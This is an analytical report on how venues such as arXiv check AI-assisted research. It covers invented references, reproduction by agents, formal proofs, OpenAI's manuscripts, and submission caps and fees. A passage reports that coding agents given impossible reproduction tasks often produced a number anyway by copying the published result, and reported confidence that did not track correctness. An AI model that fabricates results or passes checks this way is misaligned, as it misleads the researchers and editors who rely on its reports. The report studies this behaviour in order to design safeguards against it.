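In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or leftover chatbot remarks. ScienceAlert quotes arXiv's explanation that after such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper".

According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year. Some must then submit peer-reviewed work, typically three times, before arXiv lifts all restrictions.

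The ban normally covers every author, since each takes responsibility for the whole paper. In the ScienceAlert article, Kovanovic objects that members of large teams have to trust one another's specialised work, and that banning dozens of people for one person's reference would be harsh. If each author independently had a 1 percent chance of adding an invented reference, the chance of a violation would be 5 percent for a team of five and 39 percent for a team of 50.

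Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of invented references falls sharply as teams get larger. This may be because more people read the draft. arXiv treats collaborations of thousands, but not a team of 20, as an exception. It leaves the main punishment to the collaboration and may suspend only the person who posted the paper.

Kovanovic also points out that arXiv doesn't ban people for illogical arguments or poor evidence, which can do more damage to a paper than a bad reference. This difference in treatment is easier to defend on the grounds that moderators can prove a source doesn't exist much more easily than they can prove an argument is bad.

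### Does any of this identify sound research?

The best evidence for using these signs as a warning comes from papers that arXiv's moderators rejected. Zhao and colleagues found that by August 2025 an estimated 2.2 percent of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so invented references probably tend to accompany other faults. Still, 78.8 percent of the invented references were in accepted papers, because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects.

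AI-written prose is a weaker sign of poor quality. Quality at *Organization Science* fell as AI use spread, but an editor can't tell from that trend which papers are bad. The NeurIPS chairs defend their policy mainly on other grounds, arguing that AI text can stray from what its authors meant and leave reviewers to do the checking the authors skipped.

The warning also becomes less useful as AI use becomes normal. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89 percent of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Suppose 40 percent of all papers are sound. Even if every paper without such signs were sound, 33 percent of the papers with them would be sound too. An editor who rejected every paper with signs of AI would lose nearly three quarters of the sound papers, including many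 by authors who only wanted help with their English.

Unsound research such as the classifier paper can pass both kinds of check. A research agent's paper might fail a text detector, but all of its citations could be real.

Reference checks are cheap. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost at about $0.04 per paper, so arXiv could have scanned all its submissions from September 2026 for about $1,600, though people would also need time to examine the flags. But few papers fail these checks, so rejecting them hardly improves the pool. If 3 percent of submissions had an invented reference and all of those were unsound, removing them would raise the share of sound submissions only from 40 to 41 percent.

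The checks are also easy to pass, because authors can run the same software before they submit. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), an experimental study of a language model, reports that Russinovich and colleagues' tool, RefChecker, found no errors in its bibliography. The study adds that this doesn't establish that every source supports the claims near it, so somebody still has to read the sources to check.

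## Which checks test the research rather than the paper?

Someone who has a paper's data, code and logs can check the research itself at four levels of depth. The table applies each check to the classifier paper described earlier, whose code had copied test images into the training data.

| Check | What a pass shows | Would it expose the stray test images? |
|---|---|---|
| Match the reported numbers to the output files | The numbers came from a recorded run | No, because they are real output |
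| Run the code again | The code and data produce those numbers | No, because the bug runs again too |
| Repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices | The conclusion doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice | Only if somebody replaces the code that divides the images |
| Collect new data | The result holds beyond the original data | Yes, because the improvement disappears on new images |

### Matching numbers and running the code again

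If the authors supply well-organized output files, a program can match most of the paper's numbers to them in minutes. This catches misprints, such as a missing minus sign, and numbers that didn't come from any experiment. But an author who invents results can also invent an output file, unless the computing system creates the file automatically.

Rerunning the code makes forgery harder, because invented numbers need code that produces them. Forgery is still possible, since a script can print stored values or analyse made-up data. Rerunning the code can also miss honest mistakes, as the classifier paper shows.

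This check is expensive when people do it. *PaperRepro* (2026) mentions that 347 researchers worked on a project to reproduce 110 social science papers. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, cite an average cost of about $365 per study at ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the data editors of the American Economic Association. Both figures are below FARS's computing cost of $1,120 per paper, but a venue would have to pay for every submission it checked, including the bad ones.

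Brodeur and colleagues tested whether AI could take over some of this work. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with a social science paper, its code and its data. The teams had to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose further tests. Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT freely. AI-led teams had to leave the work to ChatGPT and could not examine the paper, code or data themselves.

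| Type of team | Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 33 | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 35 | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 35 | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally well, but human-only teams found significantly more major errors, meaning errors that could affect a paper's claims. The difference in the number of minor errors they found could be due to chance.

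The organisers had already reproduced all the selected results, so the percentages in the third column are sensitivities. A journal that rejected every paper an AI-led team couldn't reproduce would have rejected 63 percent of the reproducible ones. The experiment can't measure how often a team would pass a result that does not reproduce. The organisers deliberately included studies with known coding errors, so a result can be reproducible even when the code behind it is faulty.

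The teams worked between February and November 2024 and mainly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These models could run some Python code, but when that failed, a team member had to run the code on a local computer. Current agents run code and fix errors by themselves, so the 37 percent figure is out of date.

### How well do newer agents run the code?

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4 percent of the tasks right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1 percent. Claude Code got every task right for 78 percent of the papers, and Codex did so for 36 percent. Codex often failed because a software package was missing or because the code referred to folders on the original author's computer. Nearly all the tasks came from results that people had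 reproduced three times, so these figures also mainly measure sensitivity.

Results on an older test, CORE-Bench, have improved even faster. The best agent scored 19 percent on its hardest level in 2024. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent has now solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version. GPT-5.4 scored 95 percent with one set of tools and 51 percent with another, so a venue needs to test the whole system it plans to use, including the software around the model.

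Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment in which five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers. Sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long as sessions with an agent, and the agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 sessions. The five researchers co-wrote the study, and nobody independently checked whether their reproductions were correct.

Agents can also get the right number without reproducing anything. In the original CORE-Bench, 20 tasks allowed shortcuts such as reading the answer from a stored file. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible to complete because data or code were missing, and ran each three times. Given only the research files, Claude Code and Codex recognised the problem every time. When they also had the paper, Claude Code supplied a number anyway in 11 of 30 attempts and Codex in 3, often by copying the published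 result.

If a journal had given Claude Code the paper and treated any matching number as a pass, it would have passed about 95 percent of the reproducible results and up to 37 percent of the impossible ones. At that upper rate, a reproducible result would have been only about 2.6 times as likely to pass as an impossible one. The simplest remedy is to withhold the paper, tell the agent which quantity to calculate, and compare the numbers afterwards.

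Instructions can also lead agents to supply numbers they should not. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to try other defensible methods and choose results close to the published ones, Codex supplied a number in 12 of the 30 impossible attempts, up from 3 with the paper alone. Claude Code did so in 9, slightly fewer than with the paper alone, so access to the paper seems to have been the cause in its case.

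An editor can't rely on an agent to say which of its answers need checking. In repeated runs by Nadgir and colleagues, agents succeeded 93 percent of the time but reported an average confidence of 32 percent. Their confidence generally distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

### Repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices

Two careful researchers can get different results from the same data because they make different choices, such as which observations to exclude. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents independently analyse the same stock-market data. When the agents estimated how fast trading volume was changing, 95 percent of the variation in their answers came from whether they measured volume in dollars or in shares.

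A multiverse analysis runs many reasonable combinations of analysis choices to see whether the conclusion holds. Gao and Xiao divided this work among AI agents. One listed the choices open to a paper's authors, another removed the invalid ones and picked a suitable test of statistical significance, a third ran the remaining combinations, and a fourth checked the work before anyone saw the results. This cost tens of dollars per paper.

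They applied the method to ten papers from a leading management journal and reproduced the original estimates in all ten. They then calculated the share of valid combinations in which the result kept its direction and stayed statistically significant. This share ranged from 0 to 78 percent and was below half in eight papers. The results usually kept their direction but lost significance.

That doesn't show that eight of the papers are wrong. A real effect can lose significance under a more cautious test, and the agents decided which tests were appropriate. In three papers, the agents judged the authors' main choice invalid, and another expert might disagree. But in five papers, the authors explicitly told readers that a result was robust when their own data did not support that.

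*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a similar test on 20 medical papers that used an American cancer registry. The agents flagged potentially important choices in 9.5 percent of the findings they had fully reproduced, and left the final judgment to experts. This is a percentage of findings, whereas Gao and Xiao's are percentages of combinations of choices, so it does not show that the medical papers were more robust.

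An unsound paper can still pass. Invented data with a large effect built in will show that effect under almost any analysis. Someone who tests thousands of relationships can run the multiverse analysis privately and submit the few chance findings that survive. The agents may also overlook the analytical choice the result depends on, since Gao and Xiao found that their 150 agents explored a narrower range of methods than human teams.

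### Collecting new data

Only this last check can expose a chance finding or a fault in the original data. It can also be slow. *PaperRepro* mentions a psychology project that took more than five years to repeat 100 studies. In other cases it takes little work. For the classifier paper, someone could collect a few thousand new images and test both the old and the new classifier on them.

Researchers can also rebuild a method from its description without using the authors' code. New code probably won't contain the same bug, so this is a deeper check than rerunning the original code, but it is harder to automate. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) notes that a replicator has to work out details that the paper leaves out, and describes Faraday, an agent trained for this purpose. When such an agent fails, the original result may be false, the paper may have left out a detail,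 or the agent may have made a mistake.

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that benchmarks for automated replication test only whether the agent satisfies a marking scheme, matches an output or gets the code to run. An agent can do all three without showing that the paper's claim is true.

Even a successful replication with new data doesn't guarantee that a paper is sound. People who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often, and a new survey would find the same pattern, but a paper that blamed the lighters would still be wrong.

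### Auditing claims at random

A venue that can't afford to check everything in depth can check a random selection of claims. If 10 percent of a paper's claims are false and an auditor checks *n* of them:

chance of finding at least one false claim = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance of finding at least one false claim is 65 percent with 10 checks and 88 percent with 20. The formula assumes that the paper has many claims and that the auditor recognises every false one. If the auditor recognises only 70 percent of them, the chance with 10 checks falls to 52 percent.

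The author must not know in advance which claims the auditor will check. Otherwise she can get those right and be careless with the rest, and the auditor will find nothing even if half of the other claims are false. The venue should therefore collect the paper, code and data before drawing the claims to check. If the auditor finds a false claim, the author shouldn't be able to pass by correcting that one alone, because the unchecked claims are probably no better than the checked ones were.

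Random checks are poor at finding a single fatal error. If one of a paper's 50 claims is false, checking 10 at random finds it 20 percent of the time. An author can lower the odds by adding trivial true claims, which research agents can produce easily. Checking 10 claims covers everything in a 10-claim paper, but if the author adds 90 true claims, a random 10 will include the false one only 10 percent of the time. It is better to check the main claim every time and choose the others at random.

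Random audits can also deter careless authors, if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a venue audits 5 percent of its papers and checks 20 claims in each. If 10 percent of an author's claims are false, she has a 4.4 percent chance of being caught, so the penalty has to be about 22 times as large as her gain from getting away with it.

A clean audit leaves considerable doubt. If an auditor checks 20 claims and finds no errors, the share of false claims could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The audit also doesn't measure importance, since all 20 claims could be true and interest no one. And true claims don't always support the conclusion, as Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations showed.

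### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians can check a proof more conclusively than other researchers can check an experiment. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, the user states the theorem precisely and supplies a proof in which every step has to follow from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any doesn't follow, no matter how persuasive the prose or how famous the author.

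Readers still have to look for a few loopholes. Lean lets users mark a missing step with the word "sorry" and add their own axioms. Either could make a false theorem look proved, but both are easy to detect because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes.

It is harder to tell whether the formal statement means what the paper claims. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. An author who forgets these conventions can prove something different from what she intended. She can also include conditions that nothing satisfies. If a theorem concerns whole numbers that are both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about them, because there are no such numbers. The proof is correct but worthless, and only someone who understands the intended claim will notice.

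Formal proof greatly reduces how much people have to read. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science with Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that a reader comparing the formal statements with the claims has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The reader also has to check any new definitions in those statements.

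According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the results also wrote the formal versions. If it misunderstood a problem, it could make the same mistake in both, so a person needs to compare them with the original problem.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Most results took an average of about three hours of computing with ChatGPT Pro.

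About 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated math papers have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites OpenAI's repository. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it released about half of the results without full verification. The two figures may count different things, but either way people still have to check a large share of the proofs.

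Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements, among other changes. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

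The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 percent of the release, but that is not an error rate, because nobody has checked the rest in full. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Mathematicians could estimate the error rate among these by checking a random sample.

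Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. A correct proof, unlike a lucky experimental result, remains convincing however many other attempts failed. But the failures could help readers judge the unformalised proofs, especially if they showed how often the model produced a convincing argument that turned out to be wrong.

Another AI system's opinion can't settle such doubts. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the more prominent claims, and its response described the result as a serious hallucination. That is a reason for an expert to look closely, but it doesn't show that the proof is wrong.

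### What a correct proof can leave out

Mathematicians read proofs for ideas they can use elsewhere, as well as to learn whether a theorem is true. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports doubts about whether others can follow the new proofs well enough to build on them. A senior colleague of Lee's tried to read the manuscript on a problem that had long interested him, but found it so unclear that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal referee. The quality varies, though, and Infobae reports that another mathematician, Hector Pasten, thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

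A correct result can also be less original than it looks. Scientific American reports that the key step in one result by OpenAI's model Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-authored the later paper, still called the result creative, as well as elementary. Lean can't test originality, because a valid proof passes whether or not its ideas are new.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* article on the mathematician Terence Tao's vision of "big mathematics", in which large groups divide a problem into parts. People would do the creative parts, and AI would do most of the technical labour. This might help with understanding, because people would know what each part contributes.

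Formalisation may not remain the most time-consuming step. According to Mint, OpenAI said its model spent 88 hours on a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 hours formalising and verifying it. Experts may need much longer to understand the argument.

### Using AI to produce evidence instead of scores

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that developers should not train AI reviewers to imitate human reviews or predict human scores. Those scores already depend on proxies, and imitating them produces more scores without more checking. The paper proposes using AI as an adversarial auditor that looks for faults and leaves evidence others can check. For example, instead of giving the classifier paper a 7, such a system could list the images that appear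 in both the training and test data.

How much a venue can check depends on the number of claims, the time needed to check each one, and the reviewing capacity available. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, each needs 10 hours of decisive checking, and reviewers have 2,000 hours in total. They can check 20 percent of the papers. If AI cuts the work to 2 hours per paper, they can check them all, but if submissions then rise fivefold, they can again check only 20 percent.

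You and colleagues also model how closely a venue's scores follow the true value of papers. With *q* for the share that reviewers check, and *r* for the variance of the errors in proxy-based scores divided by the variance of true value:

correlation between score and true value = 1 / √(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*)

If *r* is 1, the correlation rises from 0.71 with no checking to 0.89 when reviewers check half of the papers. The second figure seems too high because the formula treats every paper as partly checked, while in the model, reviewers either check a paper or judge it by proxies. If they fully check a random half and judge the rest by proxies, the factor (1 − *q*) should not be squared, and the correlation is 0.82.

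The model's more worrying result concerns authors' incentives. Authors stop putting any effort into sound research when:

(1 − *q*) × return on improving proxies ≥ return on the first bit of honest effort

If the two returns are 2 and 1.5, the venue has to check more than 25 percent of papers to prevent this. If AI raises the return on improving proxies to 6, it has to check more than 75 percent. A venue could still look healthy just before this happens, because its reputation reflects papers written under the old incentives. However, the model has no penalty for failing a check. With a penalty, the venue could deter careless authors by randomly auditing far fewer papers.

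Some tools already work roughly as You and colleagues propose. *FactReview* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that searches the literature, examines derivations and runs available code. In a test on 300 papers, its developers report that it classified 79.2 percent of claims correctly, which still leaves a high error rate of about one in five. They also report that in a smaller test on 36 papers, reviewers who used it found more issues and spent 74 percent less time.

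The proposal is hardest to apply where no quick check can settle whether a claim is true. You et al. account for this by dividing the time a check takes by how decisive it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If checking a proof takes 15 hours and is fully decisive, the adjusted time is still 15 hours. If re-running a simulation takes 2 hours but its decisiveness is only 0.1, because the simulation may not resemble the real world, the adjusted time is 20 hours.

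As a partial remedy, Ma suggests publishing each paper with a blueprint, a diagram that links its claims to the evidence and assumptions behind them. The idea comes from Lean projects, where mathematicians break a long proof into short pieces that different people can check. Ma acknowledges that other fields have no equivalent of formal proof, so a blueprint can make an argument easier to inspect but can't certify it. Authors also need expert judgment to divide an argument well, and a research agent could draw a tidy blueprint for a weak study.

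In an interview study, for instance, an AI system could compare every quotation with the transcripts and find passages that contradict the author's conclusion. An auditor could check a random sample of quotations against the recordings. Neither check could prove that the author interpreted the interviews correctly, so the editor would still need a reviewer who knows the subject.

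## Do caps, fees and prior-acceptance rules protect reviewers' time?

Even with good tools, few venues have time to check the data and code behind every submission. Many have therefore tried to receive fewer papers by limiting how many each person may submit, charging for each one, or taking certain papers only after another venue has accepted them. Editors can apply these rules without judging whether a paper is sound or whether AI wrote it.

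A cap on submissions per person can raise the share of papers that are sound. Suppose 200 authors submit one paper each, of which 60 percent are sound, and ten people submit 30 each, of which 5 percent are sound. Overall, 27 percent of the papers are sound. If the venue allows two papers per person and the ten heavy submitters pick theirs at random, the cap removes 266 unsound papers and 14 sound ones, and the sound share rises to 55 percent. If screening passes 90 percent of sound papers and 20 percent of unsound ones, the sound share of the papers that pass rises from 62 to 85 percent. But if the ten were productive laboratories whose papers were as good as everyone else's, the cap would remove 168 sound papers and leave the sound share of submissions unchanged at 60 percent.

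### arXiv's three rules

arXiv began in October 2025 with two kinds of paper that language models produce easily. Its computer science section now takes review articles and position papers only if a journal or conference has already accepted them after peer review. The Decoder reports that authors have to supply proof of acceptance, and that arXiv may extend the rule to other subjects. According to 404 Media, arXiv presented this as stricter enforcement of an old rule. It had never officially accepted these kinds of paper, but moderators had let some in at their discretion.

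The endorsement rule for newcomers, which followed in January 2026, limits how many people can submit but not how much each person submits.

From 1 October 2026, the third rule limits each person to two new submissions per calendar month across all subjects. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and that moderators restricted the few people who far exceeded it. AI has made that limit uncertain. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

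According to The Insider, nobody may have more than three papers awaiting a decision at once, a limit that dates from 2024. A paper counts towards the monthly cap even if moderators reject it, because they have spent time on it, but not if the author withdraws it before it appears. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it.

### Limits at other venues

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, limited submissions by subject instead. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that in November 2025 it stopped taking papers about AI for about three months, apart from some empirical studies of AI in society. It did this to relieve moderators, encourage authors to post such papers elsewhere, and give itself time to write an AI policy. SocArXiv has also stopped taking new papers in the arts and humanities, where it has no moderators and receives a lot of AI-generated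 material. Submitters now need a public ORCID, a free identifier for researchers, under the name on the paper. SocArXiv doesn't verify who holds the ORCID, so this is only a small obstacle to someone who wants a second account.

Several journals have adopted caps too. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) lists recent examples, two of which appear in the table. The US National Institutes of Health announced a similar limit on grant applications in July 2025, after some researchers used AI to submit more than 40 in a single round.

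| Venue | Limit per person | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 new papers a month | The person who uploads the paper |
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*, from 2027 | 3 papers a year, with no more than 2 desk rejections | Every listed author |
| *The Accounting Review* | 8 new papers in 24 months | Each author |
| National Institutes of Health | 6 applications a year | Every lead researcher on the application |

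How a cap counts co-authors matters as much as the number of papers it allows. arXiv allows each submitter two papers a month, so five colleagues who write together can post ten by taking turns to upload them. If arXiv counted each paper against every co-author, the same five people could submit only two. But a professor who had helped six students with one paper each would then have to choose which two to submit that month. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal whose submissions tripled in a year, has had an annual quota since July 2026, with a formula designed for co-authored papers. ICLR has also announced per-author limits for its 2027 conference.

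### What happened after arXiv's cap

The number of papers arXiv received in October, a record reported by Times Higher Education, was 4 percent higher than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent, compared with average growth of about 3.5 percent a month over the previous year. The cap may have slowed growth slightly, but one month is too short to tell.

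The total is also a poor measure of moderators' workload, because arXiv's published counts seem to leave out papers that moderators declined. If the cap mainly stopped papers that moderators would have declined, they would have had less to do even though the total hardly changed. arXiv could better test whether the cap reduced their workload by comparing support tickets and waiting times before and after it took effect.

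A cap on each person also leaves plenty of room for total submissions to grow. With a cap of two papers each, 21,076 people could have uploaded everything arXiv received in October. Lawford points out that neither a quota nor a fee directly controls how many people submit, and that authors can take their remaining papers to venues without a cap.

According to Lawford, *California Management Review* introduced submission fees in September 2026 because submissions had risen sharply and its existing caps had not been enough.

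### When is a quota better than a fee?

Lawford compares a quota with a fee that produces the same expected number of submissions. Under the quota, each author may submit a fixed number of papers and cannot give or sell her places. Under the fee, she submits every paper she thinks is worth the fee.

Suppose reviewers can read four papers, and two authors, Ana and Ben, have four papers each. Ana's are worth 9, 7, 6 and 2 points, and Ben's are worth 8, 5, 4 and 1. The fee is measured in the same points.

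| Rule | Ana submits | Ben submits | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two papers each | 9, 7 | 8, 5 | 7.25 |
| Fee of 6, equally hard on both | 9, 7, 6 | 8 | 7.50 |
| Fee of 4, twice as hard on Ana | 9 | 8, 5, 4 | 6.50 |

If the fee is equally hard on both authors, it works better than the quota because Ana can submit her third good paper. But suppose Ana pays the fee herself and Ben's university pays for him, so that a fee of 4 feels like 8 to her. Ben now submits a paper worth 4, while Ana doesn't submit two worth 7 and 6.

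Lawford derives a general condition for the case where every author has *M* papers and a quota of *K*, and the values of each author's papers are spread evenly over a range of one point. The range can start higher for some authors than for others, and the starting point is the author's baseline quality. With *d* for the share of an author's papers that the fee deters her from submitting, the quota is at least as good as the fee when:

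variance of *d* + 2 × covariance of *d* with baseline quality ≥ *K*(*M* − *K*) / (*M*²(*M* + 1))

The variance is large when the fee deters some authors much more than others, and this favours the quota. The quota is also favoured when the fee mostly deters better authors, which makes the covariance positive. If the fee mostly deters weaker authors, the covariance is negative, which favours the fee.

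With ten papers per author and a quota of two, the right-hand side is about 0.0145. If all authors have the same baseline quality, the fee and the quota work equally well when the fee is about 35 percent harder on one half of authors than on the other. The harder-hit half then submit an average of 0.8 papers each, and the other half submit 3.2. Research budgets could easily differ by more than 35 percent. But choosing the better rule brings only a modest gain. When the fee is equally hard on everyone, submitted papers are worth an average of 0.90 under the fee and 0.86 under the quota, on a scale from 0 to 1.

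AI changes the comparison by giving authors more papers to choose from. If an author can submit only two papers, the average value of her best two rises from 0.70 when she has four to 0.86 when she has ten and 0.96 when she has 40. The extra papers don't have to be good on average, because she can leave out the bad ones.

A fee, by contrast, has to keep rising to hold the number of submissions steady as authors have more papers to submit. In one of Lawford's examples, the fee is 1.5 times as burdensome for half of the authors as for the rest. Once each author has 12 papers, keeping submissions at an average of two per author requires a fee so high that this half submits nothing. Submitted papers are then worth 0.83 on average, compared with 0.88 under the quota. If there were no upper limit on a paper's value, the excluded authors would still occasionally have one worth the fee.

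### Do authors know which papers are their best?

A quota improves quality only if authors can rank their own papers. Lawford cites evidence that they can. At ICML, a large machine-learning conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the result suggests that authors know something about the quality of their papers that reviewers don't.

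Authors tend to overestimate their papers' chances of acceptance. In a survey at a computer science conference, the median author gave her paper a 70 percent chance, but the conference accepted only about 25 percent of submissions. This overconfidence is a bigger problem for fees than for quotas, because an overconfident author can still rank her papers correctly and choose the best ones to submit under a quota.

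*Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (Mu, 2024) argues that if the quality of papers is already fixed, a journal can set a fee just high enough that submitting a poor paper isn't worthwhile. Suppose acceptance is worth $2,000, and a sound paper has a 50 percent chance of acceptance while an unsound one has a 10 percent chance. Any fee between $200 and $1,000 should then deter only unsound submissions. But an author who wrongly believes that her unsound paper has a 70 percent chance would pay up to $1,400. Mu adds that a fee affects how much effort authors put into their research.

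Neither a fee nor a cap helps when authors don't know that a paper is unsound. The researchers behind the classifier paper believe their result, so they would pay the fee or use one of their allowed submissions on it. Someone who submits a research agent's papers without reading them can't rank them, and Lawford acknowledges that a quota then reduces volume without improving selection. That person might have an AI reviewer pick the two best papers, but this would select partly for whatever the reviewer overrates.

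### Why a fee may only move papers elsewhere

Submission fees are common at leading economics journals. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, used AI search agents to collect the rules of the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept unsolicited papers. Of these, 113 charged a fee in July 2026, including 34 of the top 50 but only one of the bottom 50. The median fee was about $143. The count of 113 may be slightly low, because for most of the journals counted as free, the search found no mention of a fee rather than a statement that there was none.

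A $143 fee would add about 13 percent to the $1,120 in computing that each FARS paper cost, but it would multiply the cost of a $3 fake almost fiftyfold. It would therefore discourage people who submit cheap papers in bulk much more than those who pay for real experiments.

A fee works this way only if authors pay it on submission. Many open-access journals charge for publication, so an author pays nothing for a rejected paper. Fourie shows that, apart from the burden of waiting, a charge due only on acceptance doesn't deter anyone who values publication more than the charge, however poor their chances. To discourage people from submitting papers that are likely to be rejected, journals would have to charge for rejected papers too.

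Even then, a fee that shortens one journal's queue may not reduce reviewers' total work. Suppose every journal in a field accepts a quarter of its submissions, and authors keep trying until one accepts. A paper then needs four attempts on average. If one journal's fee persuades an author to start elsewhere, her paper still averages four attempts, and other reviewers do the work.

According to Fourie, a fee reduces the total demand for reviews only if it leads authors to give up, try fewer journals, or switch to journals that use fewer reviewers. For example, a fee saves a round of review if it stops someone from trying a top journal that would almost certainly have rejected the paper. In a simple model with five levels of journal, a paper goes through five rounds of review if authors always resubmit after a rejection, and an average of 1.94 if they resubmit half the time. Nobody has measured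 which of these effects is largest, because that would require records of where papers go after a journal raises its fee.

Slow decisions also discourage some submissions, so a journal that takes a year to decide needs a smaller fee than a fast journal to limit submissions to the same number. If AI tools speed up its decisions, it may attract more papers, and authors will resubmit rejected ones elsewhere sooner.

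Fees can at least raise money for reviewing. If half of a journal's submissions go to reviewers and each of these needs three reports, the journal needs an average of 1.5 reports per submission, so a $143 fee would pay about $95 per report. Only ten of the 500 journals mention paying reviewers in any form, and Fourie has no evidence on how many more reviews such payments would produce. Lawford also cites *One prompt, one paper*, a working paper by Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026) that derives the best fees and reviewing capacity when AI increases submissions.

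### Paying with reviews instead of money

A venue can also ask authors to review in proportion to what they submit, an idea that Mu traces to a 2006 paper by Azar. If each paper needs three reviews, its authors owe three. Someone who submits 20 papers then owes 60 reviews, a much greater deterrent than the three owed for one paper. The supply of reviews also grows with submissions, and authors with little money pay nothing.

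But a venue can enforce the number of reviews more easily than their quality. An author who used AI to write 20 papers could also use it to write 60 reviews. Many authors are also too inexperienced to review, and in Bergstrom and Gross's model, less accurate reviews attract more weak papers. CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, warned in 2025 that it could reject the papers of grossly irresponsible reviewers, but somebody still has to read the reviews to identify those reviewers.

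### Who bears the cost?

Avasthi (2026), who wants scientists to share more work in progress, argues that arXiv has made the pace of science depend on how many hours its volunteer moderators can spare. Researchers who use AI well can now get from a question to a result in days, so they reach the cap first. arXiv attributes the trouble to a small share of authors but applies the rule to everyone. Avasthi says it could hurt a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters, or anyone with a conference deadline. A mistaken rejection also uses up one of an author's two places, so she may hold back unusual work.

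arXiv's answer, which IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026) also reports, is that a few heavy submitters already delay everyone else's papers by days or weeks. By comparison, the laboratory with three papers could have a second colleague upload the third, or wait until the next month. The cap is much harder on people who work alone, such as the student with the thesis or a mathematician with several finished proofs.

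Co-authors can choose who uploads a paper, which also makes the cap easier to evade. The astronomy blog telescoper (2026) predicts that large collaborations will get round the limit by having different co-authors submit. Avasthi points out that a paper mill can do the same. The endorsement rule makes it harder to create new accounts, but a group of established authors wouldn't need new accounts. Funders have less of this problem because universities usually submit applications on behalf of named employees.

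Avasthi would prefer arXiv to act against the few authors who cause the trouble and to use AI for more of the checking. Under this proposal, papers with links to their data, code and records would move quickly, while others would wait for a closer look. Moderators used to restrict heavy submitters individually, but deciding whose papers are bad takes time that arXiv is short of. Automated checks could help if they were reliable enough, and arXiv says it is improving its tools. It has not said what conditions would lead it to lift the cap.

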